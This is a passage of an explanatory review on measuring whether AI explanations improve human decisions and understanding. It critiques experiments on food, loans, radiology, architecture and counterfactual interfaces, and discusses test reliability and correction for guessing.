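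If people given an explanation can't predict the AI's answers better than chance after training, a later improvement in their decisions probably has another source, such as greater willingness to follow advice. Designers can also use a prediction test to find out that an explanation is unreadable before they pay experts to use it. This works only if the test's questions cover what the explanation is for. For example, someone may see that the AI has mistaken churros for fries and overrule it without being able to predict its answer for the next plate.

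The prediction task in the food experiment was a poor example of the method. Because participants saw the true fat content, someone who ignored the explanations and always gave the true answer would have matched the AI 75 percent of the time, well above participants' average of 64 percent. Buçinca and colleagues included the true values so that nutritional knowledge would not affect the scores, but those values were a better clue to the AI's answers than the explanations were. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about whether a well-designed prediction test would have distinguished the two styles.

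The decision task was also a simplification. Online workers judged photographs of meals for a flat fee of $5, and their judgments did not affect what they ate. This task is closer to real use than predicting the AI is, but it is still a proxy for decisions made by people with experience and something at stake.

### Explanations and assisted decisions since 2020

Later experiments estimate a smaller benefit from adding explanations to the AI's answers. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks, in which people choose between fixed answers. People who received explained AI advice did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who received the AI's answers alone by only 0.09 (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If accuracy on a task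 has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a difference of 0.09 is less than one point.

Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment or selective reporting. The advantage over AI answers alone was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05 and not statistically significant in those with a low risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02.

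Haag excluded studies in which people predicted the model's output, so this analysis can't show whether explanations that make an AI easier to predict also lead to better decisions. Compared with its results, the six-point benefit in the food experiment looks unusually large. The loan study fits the general pattern. It tested four styles of explanation with 288 people, and pairwise comparisons found no significant differences in accuracy between conditions.

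Results from medicine are mixed. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that tested whether explanations affected performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyzed data from expert dermatologists and found that AI advice with explanations was no better than advice without them. A method that combined independent human and AI judgments raised accuracy by three percentage points.

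Explanations can help on some tasks even when their average effect is small. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzed two earlier studies to measure how much useful information the explanations added to what people already had. When people had to detect fake hotel reviews, all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. When they judged whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations added little to what they could see for themselves, and their decisions improved little.

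Some of the best evidence that explanations help comes from people doing their own jobs. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) gave Siemens factory workers and US radiologists an AI score for each image, either alone or with a heatmap. In both groups, the heatmaps raised balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on normal cases and the accuracy on abnormal cases. The next table shows how people responded to the AI's advice.

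| | Workers, score only | Workers, heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed correct advice | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled wrong advice | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory workers became better at both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. They had a picture of a faultless product, so they could probably check the spot that the heatmap marked against it. The radiologists accepted more good advice but, if anything, rejected less of the bad advice. Their accuracy still rose because the AI was usually right. Senoner and colleagues correctly describe both experiments as evidence that explainable AI improves performance, but only the factory experiment showed that people had become better at recognizing the AI's mistakes.

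A much larger experiment with laypeople also found a benefit that may come partly from persuasion. Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, had 4,302 people classify excerpts from radiology reports as normal or abnormal. Explanations improved performance, especially when the AI was confident or the person was unsure. People whose first impression was wrong were more likely to correct it when the AI explained its recommendation. This was true even when the AI was also wrong, perhaps because an unconvincing reason for the wrong answer made them reconsider.

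Making explanations more persuasive does not appear to help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The proportion was similar among people who also read neutral explanations from a language model, but lower among those who read explanations designed to be persuasive.

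## What people can do once the AI is taken away

Lena, the loan officer who followed the model on all 20 applications, made 16 good decisions. Her score would be the same whether she studied every recommendation closely or accepted each one without reading it, so it can't show whether she learned anything.

To find out what a user has learned from an AI, a researcher has to test her without it, once before she uses it and again afterward on new cases. She might improve just from practice, so the researcher also needs a group that does the same work without the AI. If the researcher assigns people to the two groups at random, any extra improvement in the group with the AI probably comes from using it.

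Suppose Lena's unaided score rises from 10 good decisions to 14. She has learned something about who repays loans, but she may still not know that the model compares debt with six times monthly income. In Chen and colleagues' terms, tests without the AI measure a person's version of *f*, the true answer, which can improve even if her version of *g*, the model's prediction, does not.

Performance with an AI can be a poor predictor of later performance without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people used clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without the option of AI help, then alone again. Each request for help revealed the correct position of one object. Predictions of final speed based on speed in the middle phase were too high for people who had asked for help and too low for people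 who had not.

In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI help clearly improved play in a game while it was available, but gave no reliable advantage in later rounds without it. People without access to the AI improved by 1.95 correct objects per minute between the two tests, compared with 1.32 for people who could get help cheaply, but this difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Comparing these randomly assigned groups is more informative than comparing people who asked for help with people who didn't, because those who ask may differ in other ways.

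A test without the AI can also measure motivation. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 available, then lost access without warning for three more. They did worse on those three than people who had never had the AI. But they could skip problems without penalty, so some may have skipped problems they knew how to solve.

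### Correct answers with the wrong reasons

In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested how well 160 people could classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian, before and after some of them saw explanations. Everyone read a description of the three styles and classified six buildings without help. They were then split into four groups of 40 to classify twelve more. One group had no help, another saw the correct style, named by GPT-4o, and the other two saw the correct style with an explanation. Finally, everyone classified six new buildings without help. The researchers used accuracy on these six to measure procedural knowledge, or knowing how to do a task.

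One group saw correct explanations and the other saw incorrect ones. An incorrect explanation might come with the correct label "Art Nouveau" but describe features of a different style. The researchers made sure that people could not spot the error just by checking whether the features were in the picture.

The table shows the results. The starting scores are the final scores minus the published gains, and random guessing would give 33.3 percent.

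| | No AI | Advice only | Correct explanations | Incorrect explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, alone | 54.2% | 51.6% | 58.8% | 52.1% |
| Main task | 60.8% | 87.9% | 92.5% | 86.0% |
| After, alone | 51.3% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 63.3% |
| Gain, in points | −2.9 | 13.8 | 13.7 | 11.2 |
| Written descriptions | 57.2% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 54.6% |

The results don't establish the claim in the paper's abstract that incorrect explanations impaired procedural knowledge. People who saw incorrect explanations improved by 11.2 points. They finished 9.2 points behind the group that saw correct explanations, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.085), and 6.7 points of it were already there at the start. The two groups' gains differed by only 2.5 points, or about one building for every seven people.

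A score based on six buildings measures ability only roughly, so part of the head start was probably luck. The best estimate of the harm from incorrect explanations therefore lies between 2.5 and 9.2 points. The experiment was also too small to rule out serious harm. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in final scores runs from about 20 points worse with incorrect explanations to 1 point better.

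Spitzer and colleagues also point to how far scores fell when the AI was gone, by 22.7 points in the group with incorrect explanations and 20 points in the group with correct ones. These drops mostly reflect how much the AI had been contributing. A person who copied every answer would fall from 100 percent to whatever she could score alone, without having forgotten anything. Even the group without AI dropped by 9.6 points, perhaps because the final buildings were harder or because people could reopen the descriptions of the styles only during the main task.

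Participants' written descriptions give better evidence that incorrect explanations did harm. After the last test, participants described each style in their own words. A language model graded the descriptions for correctness, and its grades agreed well with those of two human coders. Participants who had seen incorrect explanations scored significantly lower than those who had seen only the advice (p = 0.046), but not significantly lower than either of the other groups.

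Incorrect explanations therefore had a clearer effect on what people could say than on what they could do, plausibly because twelve correctly labeled photographs are good teaching material by themselves. A person can learn from them what Art Deco looks like while learning the wrong words to describe it. The group with advice alone improved as much as the group with correct explanations, which suggests that people learned mostly from the labels.

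Neither test included questions about GPT-4o, so a participant who noticed that its reasons did not match its answers would have learned something important about the AI but earned no points for it. The explanations were also a poor guide to how GPT-4o recognized buildings, because the researchers had instructed it to write the incorrect ones.

### Explanations without a recommendation

People may learn little from an explanation if the answer is already beside it. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested this by removing the answer. Participants judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fiber. Each question depended on one of eight facts, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Participants answered three questions on each fact, one before they had the AI's help, one with it and one afterward.

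The researchers scored learning by normalized change, which compares a person's improvement with the improvement that was possible. If her share of correct answers rises, the score is

(after − before) / (1 − before)

If a person's score rises, her normalized change is the gain divided by the points she could still have gained. If her score falls, it is (after − before) / before, and if her score stays the same, it is zero. Someone who goes from 40 to 70 percent gains 30 of the 60 points available, so her normalized change is 0.5. Someone who goes from 80 to 90 percent gains 10 of 20 points and also gets 0.5. A fall from 80 to 60 percent gives −0.25.

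Adjusting gains for room to improve can change how groups compare. In the architecture experiment, advice alone and advice with correct explanations produced almost identical gains in points. But the group given correct explanations started higher and had less room to improve, so its normalized change, calculated from the group averages, was 0.33, compared with 0.29 for advice alone.

Gajos and Mamykina ran three experiments, each with a different form of help from a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant. In every experiment, participants also answered some questions without the AI. After some of these, they learned only whether they were right, and after others they also saw the explanation. The table shows average normalized change. The last three columns compare performance on questions asked before and after the help, and the column to their left shows the benefit while the AI was present.

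| Form of AI help | Benefit with AI present | Learning from AI help | Learning from "right or wrong" | Learning from "right or wrong" plus explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Own answer first, then both | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three forms of help improved people's answers while the AI was present. Only the explanation without a recommendation taught them significantly more than hearing whether they were right. It taught them about as much as the explanation given as feedback, even though the AI never told them whether their answer was correct. The researchers think people paid attention to the explanation because they had to work out which meal it favored. Making people answer first did not have this effect, perhaps because they then just accepted or rejected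 the recommendation.

The scores of 0.138 to 0.189 in the "right or wrong" column do not necessarily mean that people learned from that feedback. The eight facts were split among three conditions, so each person's score in a condition depends on fewer than three facts on average. With two facts, going from one right answer to two counts as 1, but going from two to one counts as only −0.5. Someone who is right 70 percent of the time and learns nothing would therefore average about 0.08. It is more meaningful to compare the conditions with each other than with zero.

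No single experiment compared explanations with and without a recommendation. Most participants in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers, while most in the third were paid Mechanical Turk workers. This probably doesn't explain the difference in results, because a replication of the third experiment with volunteers gave the same result. The screen design might explain it, because green arrows pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the recommended answer when there was one.

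"Avocados are a significant source of fat" is a fact about food and doesn't explain how the Meal Assistant recognizes an avocado or when it might mistake one for something else. A participant could learn all eight facts and know nothing about the assistant. The assistant was also never wrong. Participants took the test within minutes of the explanation, so it is unclear how much they would remember a week later.

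### Studying a machine's rule

Some researchers in inductive logic programming, where an algorithm learns rules in formal logic from examples, give people the whole rule that the machine has learned. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) bases its definition of comprehension on school reading tests, in which a child reads a passage and answers questions about it. It defines a program's comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people can use the program to classify new cases after studying it briefly and without seeing it again.

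The definition also allows a comparison with people who study only the examples from which the machine learned. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, call the difference the explanatory effect:

accuracy after studying the machine's explanation − accuracy after studying examples alone

If people score 70 percent with the explanation and 60 percent without it, the effect is 10 percentage points and the explanation is beneficial. An explanation with a negative effect is harmful.

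One rule that Muggleton and colleagues tested was, in effect, that *X* is related to *Y* if *X* is a parent of one of *Y*'s parents. Students had to apply the rule to a family tree and name the relation. The 50 who correctly called it something like "grandparent" averaged 6.56 correct answers out of seven. The 23 who gave a wrong name still averaged 5.04, well above chance. But the rule was on the screen again when the questions began, so this experiment did not fully meet the requirement that people work from memory. In another experiment, people failed to work out a relation from examples but could apply the machine's rule for it.

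Ai and colleagues found that explanations had both benefits and harms in a single game. The Island Game is equivalent to noughts and crosses, but looks different so that people can't rely on what they already know. A player wins by taking all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine others and then faced the first 15 again, rotated and flipped. During training, all participants were told which move was right. Half also saw an explanation, in words and pictures, based on a strategy that a program had learned.

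The main comparison involved 58 people from Mechanical Turk whose starting scores were neither very high nor very low. In positions they could win in two moves, those who had seen explanations did better afterward than those who had not (p = 0.028). In positions that took three moves, the two groups started with similar scores, but the group with explanations then got worse (p = 0.005). Explanations made no clear difference in positions they could win in one move.

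The researchers propose that an explanation helps only if it is short enough to learn and easier to apply than working out the answer. The three-move rule had seven parts, and people's written answers suggested they could manage between two and four. Someone who remembers half of such a rule might do worse than someone who just looks at the board. This account is reasonable but depends on one small experiment. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect of explanations, probably in part because many people already played well.

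The program's strategy is a correct way to win this game, so a person who learns it learns about both the program and the game. But a good score doesn't show that she has learned the strategy, because she could find the right move without it. None of the 86 written answers about three-move positions described the strategy well, although about 57 percent of the moves they referred to were right.

Later work has looked for better ways to teach such rules. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, found that people learned a sorting method better when they learned its parts in order of increasing complexity. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, had language models write explanations of how to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. On two tasks from earlier studies, language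 models acting as judges rated explanations produced this way above the older hand-written ones. But people who read the circuit explanations did no better than people who learned alone. Short explanations by experts helped only people who started with higher scores.

### Feedback from an AI that may be wrong

An AI can also help people learn by commenting on their answers afterward. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyzed 74 studies of people working with AI and found that most gave participants no feedback on how each decision had turned out. Studies that gave this feedback tended to find better results from combining people with AI.

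In *Tell me more, tell me more* (Förster, Broder and colleagues, 2024), 573 people guessed whether street photographs came from Berlin, Hamburg, Tel Aviv or Jerusalem. After each answer, participants saw which city the AI had chosen. Half also saw a LIME explanation that highlighted the parts of the picture that most influenced the AI's choice, such as red-brick buildings in Hamburg. The AI was right about 88 percent of the time, and participants never saw the true answer.

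Performance was the number of correct answers in ten rounds. People answered before seeing the AI's choice, so they could not copy it. But the study had no separate test before and after, and the total includes the first round, when nobody had received any feedback. Comparing the first five rounds with the last five would have tested learning more directly.

The paper's "learning outcome" is people's own rating of how much they had learned. This rating had a correlation of only about 0.06 with the number of correct answers. Explanations had no significant effect on performance in the full sample and had a correlation of 0.05 with the ratings of learning.

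Förster and colleagues then divided people by prior knowledge, which they defined as having visited Germany or Israel at least once. Among the 233 people who had visited neither, explanations made the feedback seem more informative, which was associated with higher ratings of learning. Among the 340 who had visited at least one, explanations did not make the feedback seem more informative, but there was weak evidence that they improved performance directly (p < 0.1). The researchers had expected explanations to improve performance more for people with less knowledge.

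The study gives only weak support for the plausible idea that beginners find more that is new in an explanation, while experienced people are better able to use it. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance alone would produce at least as large a difference in informativeness between the groups about one time in six. Visiting a country is also a crude measure of knowledge, since someone from Munich who had never seen any of the four cities would count as knowledgeable.

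A person who sees the highlighted bricks might learn that Hamburg has many red-brick buildings, which would help her with the next photograph of Hamburg. Or she might learn that the AI relies on red brick to recognize Hamburg, which would help her predict that it will mistake a red-brick street in Berlin for Hamburg. The experiment rewarded only knowledge of the cities, so a participant who had learned exactly when to distrust the AI could have scored the same as one who had learned nothing about the AI.

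## Building a knowledge test that can support a comparison

Förster and colleagues could have learned more by testing people on the AI itself. But even such a test can give misleading results when researchers use it to compare explanations, because one group may have received more of the answers than the other, or the scores may depend too much on luck.

Suppose Mara's bank compares two ways of explaining its model. One group reads a page stating that income and debt affect the decision. The other group uses an interactive tool and also learns that age and years at the current address have no effect. The second group will probably score higher on a test that covers all four entries. That wouldn't show that interactive explanations teach people more, because a page that covered all four entries could have worked just as well.

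### Three interfaces with equal access to information

Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, point out that many comparisons of static and interactive explanations have this problem. They tried to avoid it in a laboratory experiment in Karlsruhe with 64 students, all from technical subjects. The students spent 30 minutes studying a model that sorted cases into two classes. Each case consisted of five numbers labeled A to E, with no real-world context, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Only A, B and C affected the class.

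Everyone could choose among the same ten cases and request counterfactuals, ten at a time, as often as they liked. The three interfaces differed in who controlled the settings that made each number more or less likely to change in the counterfactuals:

- In the fixed interface, the settings never changed.
- In the system-randomized interface, the software picked new settings at random for every request.
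- In the user-controlled interface, students adjusted the settings with sliders and could exclude a number altogether.

Afterward, the students marked which numbers affected the class, predicted the class of new cases, and chose which change would reverse a classification. The maximum score was ten points. The paper lists three prediction questions and two reversal questions, but the average score on reversals was above two, so the two counts are probably swapped. If so, someone who guessed every answer would average 4.5 points.

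| | Fixed | System-randomized | User-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge score, out of 10 | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Cases selected plus counterfactual requests | 62.6 | 98.6 | 124.1 |

The researchers had expected the system-randomized interface to produce the best understanding, but the knowledge scores did not differ significantly. The 95 percent confidence interval for user control compared with fixed settings runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.6 points better, so a large benefit is unlikely. Students with control found the task more frustrating than the other groups did, and rated their understanding significantly lower than the fixed group did.

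All groups had equal access to counterfactuals, but the averages imply that students in the fixed group requested roughly 30 sets, compared with more than 70 in each of the other groups. Sliders could also give students a hint that the fixed interface could not. If a student excluded A, B and C, only irrelevant numbers remained, and the software would probably show an error message because it could not find a counterfactual. That message would nearly give away the answer to the question about which numbers mattered.

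These differences matter less because the scores were so similar. If the user-controlled group had scored higher, the researchers could not have told whether control had helped or whether those students had just seen more. They could separate the two effects by pairing each student who has control with another who sees the same counterfactuals in the same order but cannot choose them.

### A dialogue that showed people less

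Another experiment, reported in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024), did find a benefit from letting people choose. It recruited 200 people to predict whether a model would classify someone as earning more than $50,000 a year. Participants judged ten cases without help, studied the model's answers to ten related cases with a practice question after each, and then judged the original ten again.

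One group received a report containing every available explanation. The other, the dialogue group, chose from a list of questions, such as which attributes had the biggest impact, and read the answers in a chat window. The groups started with similar scores (p = 0.39), but the dialogue group did better on the final test (p = 0.004). The published test statistic implies that a randomly chosen member of the dialogue group would outscore a randomly chosen member of the report group about 65 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

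The report group saw all the information, while the dialogue group saw only what it asked for. This is the reverse of the difference in Mara's bank, so extra information can't explain the dialogue group's higher score. But the dialogue group may have benefited from having less to read rather than from asking questions. Giving a third group short reports, each containing only the explanations that one dialogue user had chosen, would help to separate these possibilities.

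Mindlin and colleagues also excluded 93 of the 200 people from the analysis. One reason was justifying a prediction by "work-life balance", a random attribute that the explanations always listed as least important. This was meant to detect inattention, but it also tests what people learned about the model. Excluding those who failed it therefore removes some of the people who learned least, much as dropping "I do not know" answers did in the alien game. The final groups had 53 and 54 people. If they also started out equal, a similar number was excluded from each, which is reassuring.

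In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave their two groups more closely matched information. All 42 participants used the same charts to study a model that predicted bike rentals. Half could also ask a chatbot about the charts, and the others could read questions and answers on the same topics. On eight questions about the model, the chatbot group got 50 percent right and the other group 47 percent.

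The researchers do not expect a larger sample to change this result much, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 9 points worse with the chatbot to 15 points better. The information was also not quite equal, because the chatbot could look things up in the model.

### Correcting for guessing

Each of the eight questions about the bike-rental model had five options, so some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. The standard correction subtracts an estimate of how many:

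corrected score = *R* − *W* / (*C* − 1)

*R* is the number of right answers, *W* the number of wrong ones and *C* the number of options per question. Blank answers count as neither right nor wrong. *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (Frary, 1988) gives the example of someone who gets 25 right and 12 wrong on a test with five options per question. Fifteen random guesses would produce about 12 wrong answers and three right ones, so the correction subtracts three points and leaves 22. The correction lowers the overall average on the eight bike-rental questions from 48 percent to 35 percent.

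The correction assumes that people either know an answer or guess at random among all the options. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called this assumption "usually totally implausible." People can often rule out an option or two. Someone who knows none of the answers for certain, but can eliminate one wrong option out of four on each of 15 questions, will get about five right and ten wrong by guessing among the rest, for a corrected score of 1.67.

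People can also be confidently wrong. In Papantonis and Belle's study, everyone in three of the groups missed the question about the most influential input for one person. They were evidently not guessing, but the correction for guessing would give each of them −1/7 of a point, less than a blank answer would earn.

If nobody leaves a question blank, the correction doesn't affect a comparison. On a test of *N* questions, *W* is then *N* − *R*, and the corrected score becomes (*CR* − *N*) / (*C* − 1). This rescales everyone's score in the same way, so the ranking of people and the result of the statistical test between groups stay the same.

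The correction matters when one group guesses more than another. Suppose two groups each know the answers to six of ten four-option questions. One group leaves the remaining four blank and scores 6. The other guesses and averages 7. After the correction, both groups average 6.

Participants need to know about this scoring in advance. Frary recommends telling them to leave a question blank only if they can't rule out any of the options. Even then, cautious people may skip questions that would have earned them points. The correction also works only on average, so someone who makes lucky guesses still gets a higher score than she deserves.

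### How an unreliable test hides a relationship

Luck in individual scores also weakens correlations. Researchers usually express a test's reliability as a number from 0 to 1, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. With two imperfect tests,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

Suppose knowledge and task performance have a true correlation of 0.8, but the knowledge test has a reliability of 0.4 and the performance score has a reliability of 0.8. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of 0.4 × 0.8, which is about 0.57. The researcher can therefore expect to observe a correlation of only about 0.45, and even a perfect true correlation would be expected to appear as about 0.57. If she overlooks this, she might take the low correlation as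 a sign that people use one kind of knowledge to answer questions and another to do the task.

Psychologists have met this problem in research on contextual cuing, in which people find a target faster in layouts they have seen before. This learning did not correlate with how well people recognized the layouts, so many researchers inferred that it was unconscious. Vadillo, Malejka and colleagues (2021), in *Raising awareness about measurement error in research on unconscious mental processes*, concluded that the tests were so unreliable that very low correlations would be expected even if performance and awareness were perfectly related.

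The problem extends beyond contextual cuing. *Progressing, not regressing* estimated the reliability of awareness tests in 18 experiments on unconscious processing and found a reliability of at least 0.7 in only four. *Kelley’s Paradox and strength skewness in research on unconscious mental processes* points out that the reliability was close to zero or negative in half of the 18 experiments.

Small samples also make a real relationship harder to detect. *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* describes an experiment that found a correlation of 0.42 between contextual cuing and awareness. Because the correlation was not statistically significant, it seemed to support the idea that the learning was unconscious. *No evidence for contextual cueing beyond explicit recognition* describes a similar case with a correlation of 0.29 among 16 people. Its 95 percent confidence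 interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.69, which is compatible with no relationship or a strong one.

Tests for any awareness at all have the same weakness. According to *Regressive research*, a typical awareness test in this field had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting awareness that was there. When researchers pooled 67 experiments, people did score above chance.

Unreliability cannot explain every weak correlation. *The complexity of measuring reliability in learning tasks* compared a speed score and an accuracy score from the same learning task. The two scores correlated at 0.09, and correcting for unreliability raised this only to 0.12. Unreliability also shrinks a correlation toward zero without changing its sign, so it could not by itself have produced the negative correlations in the sugar factory.

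The paper on the Karlsruhe experiment reports a reliability of 0.71 for the knowledge score, based on how consistently people scored across its three parts. But the published standard deviations of the parts and the total imply a reliability of only about 0.24. The higher figure may have been calculated from the individual questions instead.

A reliability of 0.24 would limit the score's expected correlation with any other measure to about 0.49. A true difference between groups of half a standard deviation would appear as about a quarter of one, and the researchers would need roughly four times as many people to detect it.

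However, a test with low consistency can still be reliable. If marking relevant numbers and predicting new cases are separate abilities, as Speith and colleagues' account allows, a person could be good at one and bad at the other every time. Giving the same people an equivalent second test would show whether their scores on each part were stable. If they were, the researchers should report the two scores separately instead of adding them up.

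### How many questions, and how hard

The simplest way to make a test more reliable is to add questions. If the new questions are as good as the old ones, making a test with reliability *r* *n* times as long gives it a reliability of

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Making the knowledge test in the earlier example four times as long would raise its reliability from 0.4 to 0.73, and the expected correlation with performance from 0.45 to 0.61. The alien game's test has only two questions, so it could improve a lot by being longer. But the formula does not account for boredom, and people who have lost interest after 30 questions may answer the last ten at random.

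The questions also need the right difficulty. If nearly everyone answers correctly, the test has a ceiling effect, and a better explanation cannot raise the scores much. If nearly everyone fails, it has a floor effect, and people who learned a little score the same as people who learned nothing. The students in Karlsruhe scored fairly high but not at the ceiling. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that the model was too simple for control over the counterfactuals to add much. If so, harder questions would not have helped.

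A pilot study can catch these problems early. Mindlin and colleagues piloted their experiment with 80 computer science students, using medical data. The students struggled with the medical terms and could not remember numerical thresholds, and some guessed. The researchers then switched to income data and made the practice questions closely resemble the cases people had just studied. This made the task manageable, but even the final test cases closely resembled the studied ones, so the scores are weaker evidence of how well people would predict the model's output on unfamiliar cases.

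Mindlin and colleagues also adjusted the scores for the difficulty of each case, using a statistical model that estimates case difficulty and each person's ability together. In the version they used, people who answer the same cases and get the same number right receive the same ability estimate, regardless of which ones they got right. The adjustment should therefore have had little effect on the comparison between groups. It would have been more useful if the groups had answered different cases.

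### Questions that teach

Testing people before they see an explanation shows what they already know, but they also learn from the test what to look for. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, gave 70 people the same nine-question test before and after they worked with FairAware, a dashboard for checking whether a job-matching algorithm treats groups fairly. The median score rose from 39.6 to 43.2 percent, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.041). But everyone used the dashboard, so the study can't show how much people would have gained just from taking the test twice.

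Researchers could write two versions of the test and have half the participants take version A first and the other half version B. This prevents people from recognizing particular questions, although they can still infer from the first version which topics matter.

The same problem arises when a study measures both knowledge and task performance. Asking Mara whether a lower debt would have changed the bank's decision suggests to her that debt matters, which she could use in her next application. Kruschel and colleagues avoided this by asking their knowledge questions after people had made their final predictions. They also took away the chatbot and the written help so people could not look up the answers. However, a knowledge test that comes last can also measure what people learned from the task, not just from the explanation. Kruschel and colleagues limited this by giving no feedback during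 the final predictions.

One question can also give away the answer to another. "How much lower would the debt have to be?" reveals that debt affects the decision, so a researcher should first ask which entries matter and prevent people from going back to change their answers. For the Explanation Navigator, Xuan and colleagues presented the two test applicants in random order and shuffled the five questions about each. Shuffling does not remove any hints, but it keeps them from always helping with the same question.

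### Tests that researchers have already validated

Verheyden and colleagues wrote their own test because they found no validated one for fairness metrics, the statistics that FairAware displays. They also found no shared guidelines for writing one. Their test combined questions about facts, predictions and written explanations, and the multiple-choice questions had at least four options and "I don't know". Two researchers independently graded a tenth of the written answers and agreed well (weighted kappa of 0.728). This shows that the grading was fairly consistent, but not that a participant would get the same score on another day.

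The test scores did not predict who could use the dashboard to find the group that the algorithm treated worst, which 42 of the 70 people did. This may be because much of the test covered knowledge that the task did not require. FairAware shows at a glance which groups score worst, but 72 percent of the points on the test were for questions about how it combines four metrics into an overall score. Applying Shanks and St. John's information criterion would reveal this mismatch.

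Researchers have done more to validate tests of general knowledge about AI. Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, collected 282 questions, mostly from existing tests and online courses, and narrowed them to 107 multiple-choice questions. They gave these to 514 German-speaking adults and kept 51 of the questions. The resulting test, AICOS, has a reliability of 0.83. Its reliability may be slightly lower in a new sample, because the researchers chose the questions and calculated the reliability using the same people's answers. The part on understanding how AI works has a reliability of only 0.60, so it is less suitable for use by itself.

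AICOS scores correlated at 0.58 with a set of questions from two older tests and at 0.42 with a short quiz on computer and data science, but at only 0.04 with people's ratings of their own AI skills. The rating scale had a reliability of 0.77, and correcting for unreliability raises the 0.04 only to 0.05, so measurement noise doesn't explain the weak correlation.

Shorter and more specialized tests also exist. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, describes a 12-question version of AICOS with reference scores from 2,131 German-speaking adults. It also covers GLAT, a 20-question test of generative-AI knowledge validated with 355 students.

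None of these tests can replace questions about the particular system an explanation describes. Someone could get every question on AICOS right without knowing how Mara's bank decides on loans. But a researcher could use AICOS to check whether two groups had similar knowledge of AI before one of them saw an explanation.
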